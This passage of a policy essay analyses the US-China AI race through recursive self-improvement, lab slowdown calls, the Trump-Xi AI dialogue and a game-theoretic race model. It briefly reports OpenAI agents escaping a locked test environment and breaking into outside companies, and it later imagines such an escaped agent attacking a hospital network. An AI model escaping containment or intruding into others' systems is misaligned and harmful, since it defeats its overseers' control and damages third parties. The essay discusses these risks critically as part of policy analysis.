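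Copying would shrink the gap. The rival can train on the leader's answers, read its papers and hire its staff. Experiments would also limit it, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and AI can't make a training run finish much sooner just by writing the code faster. If AI speeds up only part of the work, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ factor)

If AI triples the speed of half the work and leaves the other half unchanged, research becomes only 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, research would be at most twice as fast. The table applies both limits to the example and assumes the rival can copy half of the leader's extra progress.

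| Over eight months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader three times as fast | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| The same, with copying | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Experiments limit the speed-up to 1.5 times | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| The same, with copying | 12 | 10 | 10 |

With both limits, the gap grows from eight months' worth to ten, which few people would notice. But copying works only if the leader lets outsiders use its best models.

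The rival's own models could also speed up its research once they reach the necessary level, which takes eight months in the example. If the rival's pace then triples too, the gap stops growing at 24 months' worth of progress. China's shortage of chips makes that tripling doubtful. A laboratory with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many AI researchers and more of the experiments they propose. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make Huawei's weakness matter more and China's large supply of human researchers matter less.

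### Are the laboratories speeding up?

The evidence from 2026 conflicts, sometimes within one company. In October Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon exceeded that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

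Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, so the situation may have changed that quickly. But releases can speed up without faster research, and an executive has reason to sound impressive in an interview. The October report deserves more weight because it was backed by measurements.

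AI could be making a real contribution even if the trend is steady. In many fields, each new advance takes more work than the last. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is getting harder in the same way, it may already need a lot of help from AI to keep up its usual pace.

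Outside forecasters are more confident that a speed-up has begun. In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward, mainly because it estimated that AI was already accelerating one laboratory's research. It made that estimate from outside, and the laboratory keeps this work largely private. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

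People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment by the research organisation METR in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer. The tools are far better now, so that result is a poor guide to their effect on speed today, but it is a good reason to prefer measured progress to staff surveys.

Even a very large lead in AI would take time to affect other fields. AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A new drug takes roughly ten years from first idea to approval, and more than half of that time goes on trials in people. If AI eliminated four years of laboratory work, the drug would still need six years. Trials would then limit the pace, and Chinese hospitals tend to start early trials faster and more cheaply than American hospitals do. Similarly,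 a better drone design is worth little until someone manufactures it in large numbers. An American lead in AI could therefore make China's existing strengths in trials and manufacturing more valuable, at least until AI and robots can build factories too.

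## The Trump-Xi summit of September 2026 and the debate on slowing down

If AI can help build its own successors, a laboratory may use one model to make the next before it has properly checked the first. During 2026, more and more people in the industry asked for a way to slow this down. The usual reply was that China would carry on regardless. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the risks of AI at the White House in September, two months after Kimi K3 had come within weeks of the best public American models on one widely used index. Their summit therefore gives some evidence on whether having a close rival makes governments more or less cautious.

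### The calls for a slower pace

On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a mechanism that would let the world pause AI development together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies.

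A week later, employees of the AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also supported the letter as a company. It said in a statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

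In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others, so each may prefer to keep going even if all of them would like everyone to slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds every company is one way out of it, which may explain why the people who run these companies are asking the government to slow them down.

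Neither government took up the idea. In September, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "hoax" and insisted that America was "leading China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues note. Beijing wanted AI to stay under human control, but it called talks with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing the technology (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). China's AI Plus policy also aims to spread AI faster.

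The open letter can't have led to the talks, because the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported the plan on July 21, a week before the letter, and the two presidents had already discussed AI regulation in May. K3 probably wasn't the cause either, since it came out only five days before that report, though it may have made the talks seem more urgent.

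### What the two governments agreed

Trump's officials first discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts during trade negotiations shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Joe Biden's officials had already held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

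Xi and Trump met on September 24. Xi said that the two countries could compete but might cooperate even more, and that they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The last phrase was probably a complaint about chip controls.

Each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

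| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel between governments | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| New name for the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight outcomes |

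The two texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated most of the wording together. The main difference is the name for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and on September 29 he signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese government kept writing "AI". The disagreement is harmless in itself, but Washington had announced an agreement that Beijing did not confirm, and this happened again in November on a more important subject.

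Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

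These details matter because governments would be most reluctant to use the channel when it is most needed. Suppose an American AI agent escaped, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Beijing might think the American government was responsible, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But the company would first have to notice the escape and tell Washington, and Washington would have to admit the failure to its main rival. Without an agreed threshold, officials can decide that an embarrassing incident doesn't need to be reported. Earlier crisis lines with China have failed in a similar way. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

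The summit produced no major breakthroughs, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports, but some analysts thought regular contact between officials could stop problems from escalating. Almost immediately, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

### What came of the November exchange

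On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

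Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as calling this very important. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only a general remark by Xi that the countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither a military agreement nor the "minimum guardrails" that the presidents agreed to establish according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

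Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish. But the two countries had already agreed on part of it in November 2024, when Biden and Xi declared that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version covers all major military operations, but it is vaguer, and small armed drones could still choose targets without breaking it.

It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting, and Xinhua does not mention one. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the White House meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. That meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to discuss testing methods. On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI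 Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple mathematical argument that close races are dangerous. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

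A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model then looks for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the n teams know:

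| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ ÷ (n × e) |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e) |
| Everyone's capability | For the leader, its advantage over the second team ÷ e |

More enmity makes every version more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. The last formula is the most relevant to China, because published rankings give each side a fair idea of where the other stands. Take two teams and an enmity of 0.5:

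| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage in capability | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Leader's safety level | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 80% |

With the wide gap, if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below 0.4, which makes winning worth just under 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the second team has no reason to rush. If the leader chose 0.9, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.45 it would get by losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.8. With the narrow gap, the leader chooses 0.2 by the same reasoning.

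These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure enmity or capability on these scales. But the formula shows that lower enmity, like a larger lead, can make a race safer. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.1, even the leader with the narrow gap could take every precaution.

*Racing to the Precipice* also concludes that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. That would be a reason to worry about the new dialogue, in which each government is supposed to learn how the other tests its models. The paper's formulas only partly support this conclusion. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the average chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 56% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if they know everything. Companies that can test their own models already know something about their own capability, so in this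 example learning about the other side lowers the average danger, although it raises the danger when it reveals that the race is close.

### Must there be one winner?

The model assumes a single race that ends when someone wins. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues, developers instead choose repeatedly between following safety procedures and skipping them to move faster, at the risk of a setback. If one developer can soon dominate a field, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. If dominance takes a long time, the result depends on how risky the shortcuts are, and in some conditions society would benefit from more risk-taking. A rule that helps in a short race could therefore do harm in a long one.

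Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield found in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, share the benefits, lose little if a partner cheats, gain little from cheating themselves, and share the harm if things go wrong. Companies therefore don't always face a prisoner's dilemma, and when they do, governments may be able to change the incentives, for example by making cheating easier to detect.

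Real competition in AI has so far had several winners. In July 2026 three companies' models were within three points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index, and all three found customers. A company that comes second can still earn billions and try again a few months later, so losing is less painful, which corresponds to a lower e. However, Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri found in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) that a valuable smaller prize along the way makes it more likely that someone will build a dominant AI, because it gives teams more reason to invest.

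Whether competition will stay like this depends mostly on recursive self-improvement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Some experts expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Some think AI will replace much human work without giving anyone such power. Others expect people to lose control of superintelligence, in which case nobody wins. *Racing to the Precipice* fits the first view best, though the risk of disaster in its model also reflects the third. On the second view, a Chinese company that finishes six months late would only lose some sales.

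The evidence from real companies is mixed too. After R1, Altman brought some of OpenAI's releases forward, probably by a few weeks. But calls to slow down grew louder in the summer of 2026, even though Chinese models were closer to American ones than before. Moonshot also deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks while trying to catch up. Frightening incidents may have affected people's caution more than the gap between the two countries' models did.

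### Would a larger lead buy time?

Amodei thinks the United States needs both a slower pace and a secure lead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that politics moves far too slowly for a technology that went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to Willison, he also warned in the summer that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than America's, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

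In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments and outside tests, put independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would benefit the companies that asked for them.

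The model supports the basic idea, since a bigger gap lets the leader be more careful. But the leader's nearest rival is usually another American company. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to Claude Fable 5 than China's K3 was. Even if export controls put China two years behind, Anthropic would still worry about OpenAI. This is a good argument for Amodei's rules, which would bind all the American companies, and a reason to doubt that a lead over China would make them careful without those rules.

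For the same reason, the arrival of a strong Chinese competitor may change less than people think. In the version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, adding a fourth team raises the average chance of disaster from about 63% to 68%. The real increase could be larger, because the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, while American companies and officials probably mind losing to China much more than losing to each other.

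A larger problem for Amodei's plan is that waiting would quickly use up the American lead. If Chinese laboratories are seven months behind and keep working, one wait of 90 days could cut the lag to about four months, and a second to about one. Kimi trailed by only five to seven weeks on one index, so a single wait of 60 days might let Moonshot catch up. The actual loss would be smaller, because American researchers could keep improving their models by other means during the wait. Still, this risk explains why someone who wants a slower pace at home would also want strict controls on chips and distillation.

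### Is agreement easier between near-equals?

A government that expects to win has little reason to sign an agreement. Suppose that both countries think a race has a 20% chance of disaster, and that each again values the other's safe victory at 0.5. If a country's chance of winning the race is p, then:

value of racing = 0.8 × (p + (1 − p) × 0.5)

Suppose also that an agreement removes the danger and gives each country an equal chance of ending up ahead. The agreement is then worth 0.75 to each country, the average of 1 and 0.5.

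| Country's chance of winning | Value of racing | Value of agreeing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.75 | Race |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Agree |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.75 | Agree |

A clear leader narrowly prefers to race, while two equals both prefer to agree. But if the leader thought the chance of disaster was 25%, racing would be worth only 0.71, and the leader would prefer to agree too. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore help bring about an agreement as much as Chinese progress does.

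The history of nuclear weapons supports this argument fairly well. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting the technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The two countries signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

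China's record is similar. In 1963 Beijing denounced a treaty banning most nuclear tests as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to protect their monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. It did not join the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1992, by which time it had its own arsenal.

Many people in China see American proposals on AI in much the same way. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said before the summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. A mutual pause would indeed leave the United States ahead, and if Washington also tightened chip controls, China could be further behind when the pause ended. Washington gave the suspicion some support by announcing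 its new rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. American officials, in turn, might suspect that China wants a pause to give Huawei time to catch up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion about timing. He argues, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that America should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will "decisively win", because China will then have no better option. America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. But China would have to trust a country that no longer needed its agreement. A government that feared this outcome might also attack data centres or take greater risks before the American lead became decisive.

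Even if both governments were willing to slow down, each would have to check that the other was doing so. Satellites could count missile silos, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Large data centres are visible from space, yet the top of the estimated range for Huawei's Horinger site was almost four times the bottom. Such an estimate is far too imprecise to enforce a limit, and it wouldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors or tamper-resistant chips might solve part of the problem, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to start developing this kind of tool before they needed it.

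### Does talk of a race make it more dangerous?

Rendall and colleagues think that American leaders are helping to create the race they fear. If they keep saying that the winner of AI will win everything, Chinese leaders may conclude that they must not lose, even if they weren't aiming for superintelligence. In the model's terms, such talk increases enmity. Han and colleagues similarly argue that companies' belief in a race can have real effects whether or not the race exists.

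A race could also make war more likely. Governments might give AI more control over nuclear weapons to save time in a crisis, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for launching missiles if its leaders were killed. Some analysts think AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, expects countermeasures to keep them hidden even from superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues reply that a government that wrongly feared losing its nuclear weapons could still be quicker to use them. Both countries might also believe they would win, because AI is hard to measure.

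They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with China, and avoid provoking a race. This is sensible, but Chinese companies would keep trying to catch up even if Trump stopped talking about them. Several of their leaders say they want to build AGI, and the companies compete with American ones for the same users. Calmer language would reassure governments more than it would change what companies like Moonshot and OpenAI do.

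Talk of a race also affects domestic policy. When Trump says that guardrails would endanger American leadership, he makes a close Chinese rival a reason to reject rules that might be worth having for other purposes. Bessent argued similarly after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Yet the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, when Chinese models were already close behind. The administration seems willing to slow a particular company when it sees an immediate threat, but not to accept a general limit.

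Any agreement on pace would also have to survive changes of government. The 2024 talks in Geneva had no second round before Biden left office. What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 has no treaty behind it and depends heavily on the two men. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. A channel with permanent staff and a clear definition of an incident would have a better chance of lasting, and the two governments could set one up without agreeing on who is ahead.
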